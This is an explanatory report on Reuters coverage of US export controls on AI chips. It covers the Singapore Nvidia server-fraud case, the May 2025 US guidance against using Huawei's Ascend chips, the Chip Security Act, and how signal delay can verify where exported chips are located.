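# Karen Freifeld's Reuters reporting on AI chip smuggling and the US guidance on Huawei's Ascend chips

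## Freifeld's subject: the export rules and the route through Singapore and Malaysia

Karen Freifeld is a Reuters correspondent who reports on US export controls, the rules that govern which American goods and technology a company may send abroad, to whom, and for what use. Much of this reporting now concerns the chips used to train and run AI models, and the US government's attempt to keep the best of them out of China. *Karen Freifeld*, an author page on the Daily Signal, which reprints Reuters stories, gives the job title. iTnews, an Australian trade site, carried stories by Freifeld and a colleague, Alexandra Alper, in 2020 on the curbs on the Chinese company Huawei and in September 2022 on the chip controls that the Biden administration was preparing. The Japan Times' author page, also titled *Karen Freifeld*, lists two stories from May 2025, one on the plan to rescind a Biden-era chip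 rule and one on new curbs on chip-design software.

Some of the stories draw on public documents. The October 2022 report that Washington had put the Chinese chipmaker YMTC and 30 other firms on its "unverified" list relied on an official listing, and a March 2021 story on the phone maker Xiaomi relied on a judge's ruling. A 2020 story on Huawei drew on trade lawyers. Other reports rely on people Freifeld does not name. *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on government devices, sources say* (Freifeld, 2025), for example, describes a ban inside the department that runs export controls. Readers can check a listing or a ruling themselves, but they depend on Reuters' judgement when sources are unnamed, so it makes sense to treat those reports as more tentative until a document supports them.

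### The rules on AI chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its rulebook, the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), sets out which goods need a licence, for which destinations, buyers and uses. Advanced AI chips fall under entry 3A090 of the control list, which defines them by performance rather than by brand or model.

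A performance threshold gives chipmakers a reason to design chips just below it, and Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, did so. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes what happened. In October 2022 BIS imposed controls on certain advanced chips bound for China. Nvidia responded with versions for the Chinese market that fell below the threshold, and in October 2023 BIS tightened the rule to cover them. Nvidia then offered an even weaker chip, the H20. In 2025 BIS began requiring a licence for the H20, then approved its sale in August on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

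Those rules dealt mainly with what could go to China. The AI Diffusion rule, which BIS issued on 15 January 2025, dealt with everywhere else. It would have sorted the world into three tiers:

- The United States and 18 close partners could receive advanced chips without a licence.
- Most other countries would have received them through data centres that BIS had approved in advance, with a cap on the total computing power each company could place in each country.
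- For China, Russia, North Korea and the rest of the third tier, BIS would have presumed to refuse.

The rule also covered Chinese customers who rent computing power through cloud services and restricted access to the weights, or learned numbers, of advanced US models. A month before it came out, Freifeld and Alper reported in a story iTnews carried that large cloud providers might become gatekeepers for AI chips outside the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

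In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) loosened its control on direct chip sales to China. Exporters already needed a licence for chips such as Nvidia's H200, and BIS refused applications by default. Its *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) announced that BIS would now judge applications for the H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips case by case, following a decision that President Trump had made public in December.

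The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets the limits. A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance combines how many operations a chip performs each second with the precision of each one, and memory bandwidth is how fast the chip exchanges data with its memory. The exporter must show that American customers will not wait longer for their orders, and may send China and Macau no more than half the volume of that product it has shipped for use in the United States. An independent US laboratory must test samples from every shipment. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers, and the application must list remote users from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

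The change covers exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for chips re-exported to China from another country, and for buyers elsewhere whose parent company is Chinese. The change therefore did not ease the rules for servers that reach China through Malaysia. Direct sales were also slow to follow. AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, telling Congress in July of "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far". The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China* later reported, citing three unnamed people, that Kessler had pressed staff to speed up approvals.

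### How diversion works

Transshipment, the movement of goods through a third country on the way to their real destination, is an ordinary part of trade. Diversion means sending a controlled item to a buyer or country other than the one declared to the seller or the government. With AI chips the item is usually a whole server. As Gao and Hawkins explained in *Singapore probes potential fraud in Nvidia AI chip shipments* (2025), Nvidia relies on companies such as Dell, Super Micro Computer and Hewlett Packard Enterprise to build servers around its chips, and those companies sell to data-centre operators either directly or through intermediaries. A diversion along that chain runs roughly like this:

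1. A US server maker receives an order from a company in a third country, say Singapore.
2. The buyer declares itself the end user: it will keep the servers and run them, or lease them out.
3. The server maker screens the buyer, finds no blacklisted name and no forbidden destination, and ships.
4. The buyer passes the servers on, perhaps through more companies and a second country, until they reach someone to whom the maker could not lawfully have sold.

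Singapore and Malaysia were not on the list of countries for which such shipments need a US licence until November 2026, according to the Wall Street Journal report quoted in Political Wire's *Commerce Moves to Crack Down On Chip Exports* (2026). Before that, these shipments depended mainly on the declaration in step 2.

The buyer's statement about what it will do with the servers is a weak safeguard because the server maker can't verify it at the time of sale. The company may exist, its address may be real and its payment may clear, even if it is lying about its plans for the next month. The seller can check later, and Gao and Hawkins cite a December 2024 report that Nvidia had asked Super Micro and Dell to audit customers in Southeast Asia and verify that they still had their servers. But an audit shows only where the servers are on the day of the visit.

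Controlled chips have reached China inside servers. Reuters reported in 2024 that Chinese universities and research institutes had obtained advanced Nvidia chips in machines made by Dell, Super Micro and Taiwan's Gigabyte. Reuters repeated that finding in a March 2025 story, which The Financial Express reprinted as *Servers used in Singapore fraud case may contain Nvidia chips, minister says*.

Sales statistics are weaker evidence, although American critics of Singapore emphasised them. The same Reuters story put Singapore at 18 per cent of Nvidia's revenue in its latest financial year, second only to the United States. That figure was based on where customers were invoiced. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2 per cent of revenue, and Tan (2026), in *Man handed 41 charges in relation to Nvidia chips case*, reports that a Singaporean minister had told Parliament that goods physically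 delivered there made up less than 1 per cent. Nvidia has since begun to sort revenue by the location of customers' headquarters, as Yong noted in *Singapore charges one more individual with AI chip fraud* (2026), and on that basis the United States, Taiwan and China account for 98 per cent. These figures don't rule out smuggling through Singapore, because goods can pass through a port without a local customer using them, as the Singaporean authorities say the servers in their own case did.

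### The Singapore case

On 26 February 2025 Singapore's police carried out raids over suspected fraud in the purchase of servers, and the next day prosecutors charged three men. Two of them, Alan Wei Zhaolun and Aaron Woon Guo Jie, were chief executive and head of sales at Aperia International. The third, a Chinese national named Li Ming, controlled a firm called Luxuriate Your Life, according to the police.

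K Shanmugam, Singapore's home affairs and law minister, described what the government knew on 3 March, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Transcript of Media Conference With Mr K Shanmugam* (2025). The inquiry had begun with an anonymous tip, which did not come from the United States or any other country. Dell and Super Micro had supplied servers to companies in Singapore, which were then sent on to Malaysia. Shanmugam said the government did "not know for certain at this point" whether the servers stopped there. He said only that they "may contain Nvidia chips", and asked Washington and Kuala Lumpur for information. Malaysia's trade ministry said the same day that it was investigating, as The Star reported in *Miti investigating allegation Nvidia's AI chips moved to Malaysia from Singapore* (2025).

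Prosecutors then told the court that the case involved transactions worth $390 million (Digital Watch, *Singapore fraud case involves $390 million in transactions*). The wider inquiry covered 22 people and companies.

Singapore is prosecuting the case as fraud by false representation, not smuggling, under section 424B of its penal code. The offence carries up to 20 years in prison, and the alleged victims are the suppliers. In April 2026 prosecutors charged a fourth person, Aperia International's chief financial officer Jenny Lim. The Singapore Police Force's *Fourth Individual Charged In Relation To The Case Involving Fraud* (2026) described the offence as a conspiracy with Wei and Woon to deceive Dell's Singapore branch by falsely naming Aperia International as the servers' end user. The charge does not allege a breach of US export law. Six days later Shanmugam told Parliament, in the Ministry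 of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026), that Singapore enforces only its own laws, though it expects companies there to take account of other countries' controls.

On the police's wording, that charge requires prosecutors to show that Aperia International was not the end user, but not to identify who was. In March 2025 Shanmugam had also described a second possible offence, in which companies gave Singapore's agencies false customs-related declarations about the servers' ultimate destination. To prove that, investigators need to know where the servers went, and much of the evidence is abroad. The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang* (2026), published on 12 November, shows that they had obtained little of it. The police had been trying to find out whether servers left Malaysia. Super Micro had given "limited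 cooperation", and repeated requests to the US Justice Department and the FBI since September 2025 had brought limited help. More than twenty months after the raids, the government still had not publicly established a final destination.

The fraud case has still grown. According to the Singapore Police Force's *Four Individuals Face Additional Charges And Four Companies Face Charges* (2026), prosecutors brought further charges against all four people in July 2026 and charged companies for the first time: three in the Aperia group, and Luxuriate Your Life. The police added Asus to Dell and Super Micro on their list of deceived suppliers, and dated the false end-user claims from November 2023 to February 2025. Li allegedly told Super Micro that Luxuriate Your Life would keep the servers and lease them to other firms. The police also barred the sale of a bungalow worth about S$55 million, and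 say Wei put about S$38 million in criminal proceeds towards it. Lawyers for Wei and the three Aperia companies told Alkhatib (2026), in *Nvidia chips case*, that their clients will contest every charge. They described the deals as commercial transactions that had to comply with the rules of several jurisdictions at a time of "regulatory flux".

On 13 November 2026 prosecutors charged a fifth person, Shi Bingzhe, with 41 counts of handling the benefits of that alleged fraud. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips fraud* (2026) reports the allegation that two companies where Shi held senior posts acquired 917 servers from Aperia International in 41 transactions. If that is right, the servers had at least one more owner after the company that had called itself their end user, which is step 4 of the pattern above. The allegation still does not establish which country the servers ended up in. By then five people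 and six companies had been charged, and the title of the police notice, the Singapore Police Force's *Fifth Individual and Two Additional Companies Charged In Relation To The Case* (2026), still called the matter fraud on suppliers of servers.

The inquiry that began in February 2025 also covers Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company that buys from Nvidia. In February 2026 the police concluded that they had too little evidence to charge its former chief executive, Alice Huang, over the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry started. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong confirmed on 24 November that the investigation was under way, as AsiaOne reported in *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting* (2026).

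### The DeepSeek question

The case drew much of its attention abroad because of its timing. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a free AI assistant that it said used less data than US models and cost a fraction as much, and the news helped cut around $1 trillion from the value of US technology stocks. Either DeepSeek had done this with chips that the export controls should have kept from it, or the controls had perhaps mattered less than their supporters hoped.

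Reuters reported within days that the Commerce Department was looking into whether DeepSeek had used US chips that companies may not ship to China. Freifeld wrote the report. Her byline appears on a reprint dated 2 February, *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips* (Freifeld, 2025), and The Star carried the same text, dated 31 January, as *US looking into whether DeepSeek used restricted AI chips, source says* (2025). The report cites one unnamed person familiar with the matter for the news of the inquiry. A source also said that organised chip smuggling to China had been tracked out of countries including Malaysia, and Business Day's *US probes use of restricted AI chips in DeepSeek model, source says* (2025) put that detail under its headline. The report did not give any findings from the inquiry.

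Bloomberg soon added that US officials were examining whether DeepSeek had bought chips through third parties in Singapore. So when Singapore charged three men over servers a few weeks later, the local press linked the case to a transfer of Nvidia chips to DeepSeek. But the minister, Shanmugam, called the case "unrelated" to the speculation about evading US controls. When a reporter asked whether any chips had gone to China, and to DeepSeek specifically, Shanmugam replied that the servers were known to have gone to Malaysia. Shanmugam added that there was some basis for assuming they had travelled further, but declined to speculate. Nvidia said it had no reason to believe that DeepSeek had obtained controlled products from Singapore, according to The Star's *Man allegedly linked to Nvidia chips case in Singapore* (2025).

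Claims about which chips DeepSeek owned were no better supported. Alexandr Wang, then head of the US company Scale AI, said DeepSeek had as many as 50,000 banned Nvidia chips, but provided no evidence when Reuters asked for it. DeepSeek said it had used H800 chips, which it could have bought legally in 2023, and disclosed a cluster of older A100s.

In December 2025, Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a more specific allegation, again from unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was developing a new model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. According to the report, smugglers installed the chips in data centres in countries where their sale was legal, waited for them to pass inspection, then dismantled the equipment and shipped it to China. If true, this method would evade even the customer audits that Nvidia had asked for. The report did not identify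 the countries, so the destination of the Singapore servers remains uncertain.

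## May 2025: the US warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips

On 13 May 2025, BIS warned companies in every country that using Huawei's Ascend chips, which compete with Nvidia's AI chips, could break US export law. The rules described so far are meant to keep American chips from Chinese buyers, but this warning concerned chips that Chinese companies design themselves.

BIS issued the warning and two companion documents on the day it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion rule. One document concerned the use of US chips to train AI models for Chinese companies, and the other gave exporters a list of warning signs of diversion. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) gives examples of these signs, including a customer with almost no online presence and a data centre that cannot show it has the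 electricity and cooling to run the servers it wants. Checking for such signs tests the kind of end-user declaration at issue in Singapore.

### What BIS warned against

BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) covers any chip that meets the performance thresholds of 3A090 if its developer or producer is in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo, or has its headquarters or ultimate parent there. It names Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples, so the warning also covers comparable chips from other Chinese designers and would cover later Huawei models. Huawei was about to unveil new AI chips in September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026).

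General Prohibition 10 (GP10) was already part of the EAR. It forbids anyone to sell, buy, order, finance, store, transport, use or service an item under US control if they know that an export violation connected with it has occurred or is about to occur. The rule can therefore apply to people who had no part in the violation, such as a bank that lends money for the purchase or an engineer who repairs the server. BIS lists imprisonment, fines and the loss of export privileges among the possible penalties. BIS makes one exception, for anyone who obtains a chip solely to find out what it can do, for instance by taking it apart in a laboratory.

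### The legal argument

How does US law reach a chip that Huawei designed in China and that a customer in a third country wants to buy? BIS gets there in five steps:

1. US controls can cover goods made abroad with certain US software or technology, or with equipment derived from it. Lawyers call this the foreign direct product rule. BIS considers it likely that the makers of every Chinese-designed chip in the 3A090 class used such tools.
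2. If so, the designer probably needed a US licence to send its design files to the factory, and the factory needed one to send the finished chips back. The involvement of certain companies on the Entity List, a US trade blacklist, would have required a licence too.
3. Unless BIS granted those licences, somebody probably broke the EAR in making the chip. BIS presumes that this happened with the three Ascend models.
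4. GP10 applies only to people who know of the violation, but the EAR counts awareness of a "high probability" as knowledge. By publishing the guidance, BIS put the whole industry on notice of that probability.
5. Anyone who then buys, finances or uses an Ascend chip risks breaching GP10, whatever country they are in.

The rest of BIS's argument depends on the first two steps, and BIS hedges both. It cites regulations for them but offers no evidence about how any particular chip was made.

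*Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025), by a former Commerce Department official, traces the fourth step to a precedent from the war in Ukraine. Until then, BIS had typically applied GP10 to companies that reported their own violations and needed permission to keep handling the goods. In March 2022, it began publishing a list of aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent breach of US rules, so that nobody who serviced one could claim ignorance. The aircraft list was better supported than the chip guidance, because each entry was a specific plane with an identified flight, whereas BIS presumes a violation for every unit of a chip model.

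### A buyer in a third country

Suppose a Brazilian data-centre company with no American owners wants servers containing Ascend 910C chips. It has to make enquiries before ordering, because ordering is one of the acts that GP10 forbids. Under the guidance, it should ask its supplier to confirm that BIS authorised both transfers in the second step: the production technology going to the factory, and the chips coming back. The supplier would presumably have to get that answer from Huawei.

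If BIS did authorise both, the presumption no longer applies. If not, the company could try to show that the chip is outside US jurisdiction, but it would need to know what software Huawei's designers used and what machines the factory ran. Lawyers at Crowell & Moring think a company can overcome the presumption in principle, but that doing so would be hard in practice. The remaining option is to ask BIS for permission. The lawyers add that the existing licence exceptions for advanced chips don't help, because GP10 requires a separate waiver.

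If the company buys the Ascend chips anyway, the purchase, the daily running of the servers and each repair could all be treated as violations. US authorities may struggle to jail anyone in Brazil, but the company could lose its export privileges and, with them, access to American technology, including any Nvidia chips it hoped to buy.

### "Violates" and "risks violating"

BIS worded its press release more strongly than the guidance itself. In the original release, BIS said that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world violates US export controls", according to the Financial Times text reproduced in Slashdot's *US Warns Against Using Huawei Chips 'Anywhere in the World'*. News outlets led with that phrase, including Bloomberg Law in *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip ‘Anywhere’ Breaks Its Rules* (2025). In the guidance, published the same day, BIS wrote only that using the chips "risks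 violating" the controls.

BIS then changed the release. The version now online, BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips, "including specific Huawei Ascend chips". It is still dated 13 May, but a note in Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025) dates the update to 16 May. Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens ‘Legal’ Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance* (2025) reported that BIS kept the guidance itself.

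A breach of GP10 requires an export violation connected with the chip and a person who knows of it. The first wording implied that both conditions were met for every Ascend chip and every user. It made no exception for a chip that BIS had licensed or for the laboratory testing that BIS exempts. "Risks violating" fits the legal argument better because a company can try to rebut a presumption.

The change probably made little difference to anyone's legal exposure, because the binding rule, GP10, was the same before and after 16 May. Press releases aren't legally binding, and WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) describes even the guidance as "nonregulatory".

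### The TSMC inquiry

Freifeld had already reported on an inquiry concerning Taiwan's TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker. The inquiry gives BIS's presumption some factual support, at least for the 910B. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B and found silicon made by TSMC. It matched a chip TSMC had produced for Sophgo, a Chinese design company.

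Freifeld's *TSMC could face US$1 billion or more fine from US probe* (2025) reported in April 2025 that the Commerce Department was investigating this work and that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle. Claims Journal published the same story as *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), with a closing credit to Freifeld. Two unnamed people were the sources for the possible fine. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the RAND think tank, said on the record that TSMC had made nearly three million chips to the design that Sophgo ordered, and that they had probably ended up with Huawei.

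TSMC's factories use American equipment, so it needs a US licence to make any chip for Huawei, or certain advanced chips for any customer in China. If the Sophgo chips went to Huawei without one, the 910B was made in violation of US export controls, as BIS presumes. TSMC told Reuters that it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020 and was cooperating with the Commerce Department, but it could have supplied Huawei through Sophgo without knowing it. In October 2024, Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei. The department put Sophgo on the same trade blacklist as Huawei in January 2025.

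The sources based the possible $1 billion fine on the legal maximum, which is twice the value of the transactions, so the figure implies at least $500 million of chips. Actual penalties can be far lower. In 2023 the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million over shipments to Huawei worth more than $1.1 billion, roughly a quarter of their value. When Freifeld wrote, the department had taken no public action against TSMC. The department normally starts by sending a company a proposed charging letter, which gives the company 30 days to respond.

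Freifeld's sources linked the TSMC part to the 910B. For the 910C and 910D, BIS's guidance still relies on an inference about the tools that designers and factories use.

### How many Ascend chips there were

A month after the guidance, Jeffrey Kessler told a congressional hearing that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips in 2025, and that most or all of them would go to companies in China. Martina, Shepardson and Freifeld reported this for Reuters in *Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*. Kessler also said that no new restrictions on US chip sales to China were imminent.

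Kessler was answering lawmakers who worried that China was gaining ground, and a low figure helped the case that the controls worked. But Kessler also warned them against "a false sense of security", according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Outside estimates ran higher. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* tests a very aggressive assumption of 800,000 chips in 2025, which it calls double the highest public estimate. The Council calculates that even then, Huawei would have produced about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total AI computing power that year.

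Kessler's number is not directly comparable to Heim's three million. Heim counted pieces of silicon that TSMC had made over several years, and each Ascend processor contains more than one. Kessler gave Huawei's production capacity for a single year. If Huawei had kept a stock of TSMC parts, it could perhaps have assembled more processors than new manufacturing alone would allow.

If Kessler was right about where the chips would go, a company like the Brazilian one could have bought few Ascend chips, and the guidance would have served mainly to warn future customers.

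### China's response and the lawyers' doubts

China objected before BIS changed the press release. On 15 May a commerce ministry spokesperson, He Yongqian, accused the United States of "abusing export control measures" and said the guidance threatened global chip supply chains. Joe Cash, not Freifeld, wrote the Reuters story about these remarks.

On 19 May the ministry acknowledged the new wording but said that the substance was the same, according to *China urges U.S. to correct discriminatory chip export guidance* (2025), a report by the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN. The ministry accused Washington of overreach, of trying to interfere with how Chinese firms use Chinese chips inside China, and of breaking the understanding the two governments had reached days earlier in Geneva, where they agreed to cut tariffs. The timing might suggest that BIS softened the release to placate Beijing,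 but the agency could equally have been bringing the release into line with its own guidance.

The ministry was right about the scope of the guidance, which BIS addressed to "all persons and companies in the United States and abroad". It covers a data centre in Shanghai as much as one in Brazil. In practice, it puts the most pressure on companies that need American technology or do business in the United States.

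On 21 May the ministry went further, warning that any organisation or individual that helps enforce the US measures risks liability under China's anti-foreign sanctions law, according to a spokesperson's statement reported in China Daily (Wang, 2025, *China urges US to rectify restrictions on advanced Chinese chips*). Multinationals may therefore face trouble in China if they openly reject Ascend chips because of the guidance, and in the United States if they buy them.

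BIS did not issue a new rule, which is one reply to the charge of overreach. GP10 and the foreign direct product rule were already in force, and people familiar with the matter stressed to the Financial Times that the bureau had only clarified how it read existing rules. But before 13 May a buyer could plausibly claim not to know how Huawei's chips were made, and the guidance largely removed that defence. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) compares the guidance to an "is informed" letter, with which BIS tells a single company that it needs a licence, but addressed to a whole industry. The law firm concludes that the guidance in effect requires a licence for any use of these chips.

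Crowell & Moring's lawyers point out that the restrictions apply to non-Americans abroad whose only link to the United States is the foreign direct product rule. If BIS is wrong about the tools used to design or make a particular chip, it has no jurisdiction over a foreign company's use of that chip.

Lichtenbaum raises a narrower doubt about how broadly BIS interprets the listed acts. In meetings with industry groups, BIS officials said that most activities connected with these chips would raise a GP10 issue, such as exporting a part that somebody else builds into a server containing an Ascend chip. They also said that updating software that supports the chip would count as servicing it. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis unclear, because the company that supplies the part arguably isn't using or servicing the chip. He asks BIS to put its interpretation and reasoning in writing. The objection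 seems sound for the exported part but is weaker for the software update, which at least helps the chip run.

### The Malaysian project

Within a week of the guidance, Malaysia, where the servers in the Singapore case had gone, announced the kind of project BIS was warning against. On 19 May it launched a national AI infrastructure programme. According to Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*, the deputy communications minister said in a speech that the programme would run models such as DeepSeek's on Huawei's Ascend chips. This would have been the chips' first deployment outside China.

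The next day, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, shared reports of the speech to justify repealing the AI Diffusion rule, arguing that countries would turn to Huawei if Washington made American chips hard to buy. The deputy minister's office then retracted the remarks about Huawei. Huawei told Fortune that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia and that the Malaysian government had bought none.

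So there may never have been a deal that the guidance could have stopped. The office issued its retraction soon after the US warning. Fear of penalties is a plausible reason, but Lim's report does not establish why.

### The guidance since May 2025

Three months later, Lichtenbaum described how BIS was applying the guidance, based on what officials had told industry groups, and cited no penalty or court case over an Ascend chip. The aircraft precedent suggests that BIS could get much of what it wanted without penalties or court cases. A bank or server maker that depends on American technology has reason to avoid the chips as soon as BIS names them.

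BIS revised its chip rules again in November 2026. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, formally rescinded the AI Diffusion rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) lists no change to the GP10 guidance among the main changes. BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for advanced chips, so the first step of the argument against Ascend still has a legal basis. BIS also made it harder for chip factories to treat an advanced chip from an unapproved designer as falling outside 3A090, which tightens the rules on orders like the one TSMC took from Sophgo.

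## From May 2025: bills, hidden trackers and software to locate exported chips

Eight days before BIS issued its Ascend warning, Reuters reported a plan in Congress to deal with an older problem, American chips that are exported to one country and end up in another. The plan came from Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and former particle physicist. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill* (2025), which Foster's website reprints without a byline, describes a bill that would give the Commerce Department six months to write rules requiring a way to verify that AI chips, once sold, are where their export licences allow. Foster also wanted to prevent chips without a proper licence from starting up, which Reuters described as technically harder.

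Nvidia had said publicly that it could not track its products after selling them. Foster said that much of the technology needed for tracking was already in the chips, and independent experts told Reuters the same. Two unnamed sources said Google already tracked the AI chips in its own data centres. A smuggler, however, would try to defeat the tracking, which Google has no reason to do.

Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, told Reuters that such checks would give only a country-level location. He thought this would still help BIS, which has no idea which exported chips to investigate first. Investigators in the Singapore case similarly do not know where the servers went after Malaysia.

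### The Chip Security Act

Foster became a co-sponsor of the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga, both Republicans, introduced that May. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the bill covers chips under 3A090 and computers containing them under a related entry, 4A090. Cotton's Senate version, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*, would give exporters 180 days to equip these products with location checks. Exporters would also have to tell the Commerce Department if a product turned up outside the location on its licence, or if someone had diverted or tampered with it. Stronger protections would come in a later phase.

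An amendment text from August 2025, published by the House Rules Committee (2025), gave the industry a year instead of 180 days. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its own version in March 2026 by 42 votes to 0, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's wording. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on any covered product exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. A chip already running in a data centre abroad would therefore seem to be exempt until it changed hands or moved.

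The Commerce Department could in principle carry out the law without any chip reporting its position. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, lists the options as facility inspections, company attestations and location signals from the chip. An attestation would be another company declaration, like the end-user statements in the Singapore case, but made later. Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which could give owners time to move equipment. The objection seems fair, since smugglers allegedly waited out inspections before sending Blackwell chips to DeepSeek.

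By July 2026, supporters had found a way to get the bill through Congress. Senator Banks's office's *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reproduces a report that the Senate's version of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence bill, would include the Chip Security Act and two others:

- The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, a generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
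- The MATCH Act concerns the equipment used to make chips.

Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, which makes it an attractive place to put measures that might stall on their own. By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but only the Armed Services Committee had approved the Senate's (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, described Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed and expected the text within days.

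The Chip Security Act was close to passing in early December 2026 but not yet law. If it passes that month with the House committee's deadline, the Commerce Department will have until December 2027 to impose the requirement.

A separate bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would reward whistleblowers who give BIS credible information about smuggling. The Senate passed it without objection on 20 May 2026, according to California Insider's *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling*, and its sponsors then sought its passage in the House.

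### How signal delay limits a chip's distance

Most of the technical debate concerns location signals from the chip. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, sets out the method. GPS is more precise, but equipment costing about $200 can fake it, and satellite signals may not reach the inside of a data centre. The institute recommends measuring how long a chip takes to answer a message:

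1. A server at a known place sends the chip a fresh challenge, such as a random number, and starts a clock.
2. The chip uses a secret key stored inside it to produce an answer that no other device could give.
3. The server checks the answer and stops the clock.
4. Half the round-trip time, multiplied by the speed of the signal, gives the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 km a millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a chip's reply after 10 milliseconds. The signal can have travelled at most 2,000 km there and back, so the chip is no more than 1,000 km away. The Chinese city of Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, and a reply from there would take at least 26 milliseconds. The chip therefore can't be in Shenzhen, although the test doesn't show exactly where it is.

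An owner who wants to hide a chip's location can delay its reply. If the owner adds 20 milliseconds, the reply shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km of the server, a range that includes both Malaysia and Shenzhen. But the owner can't make the reply arrive sooner than the distance allows. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) calls this "one-sided evidence", because a fast reply shows that a chip is near the server but a slow one doesn't show that it is far away. IAPS therefore suggests a strict time limit. If a chip replied too slowly, the regulator would treat its location as unproven and investigate.

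This guarantee depends on the regulator calculating distance from a physical speed limit. If it uses typical internet delays instead, a chip may look nearer than it is, because a private fibre line can carry a reply faster than the crowded public internet. Radio and satellite links can also be faster than fibre. To allow for every route, the regulator can use the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300,000 km a second, which increases the 1,000 km in the example to 1,500 km and still rules out Shenzhen. But more chips that are where they should be will then fail the test, perhaps more than half of them in some arrangements, according to IAPS.

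Ordinary internet routing can make location estimates imprecise even when nobody cheats. IAPS found an average round trip of about 356 milliseconds between Seoul and Shanghai, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, even though Bratislava is about nine times as far away. A reply that slow shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, which could be anywhere on Earth. The remedy is to put servers close to where the chips are supposed to be. Tests in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates* located one chip to within 79 km in a region with many servers, but another only to within 298 km because the nearest trustworthy server was farther away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an estimate that a worldwide network would need "several dozen" servers.

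The check also depends on the secret key staying inside the chip. If someone could copy the key from a chip in China, a computer in Malaysia could answer in that chip's place. The servers need protection too, because anyone who controls them can report false times. In one experiment that IAPS describes, manipulating a third of the servers shifted a device's apparent location by about 700 km. Avellar and Grunewald (2026) report in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that researchers have built a rudimentary version of the system for Nvidia's H100, so the basic method works on an export-controlled chip. They add that a chip can answer only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the system can't detect a chip in a lorry or a warehouse.

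### The trackers in server shipments

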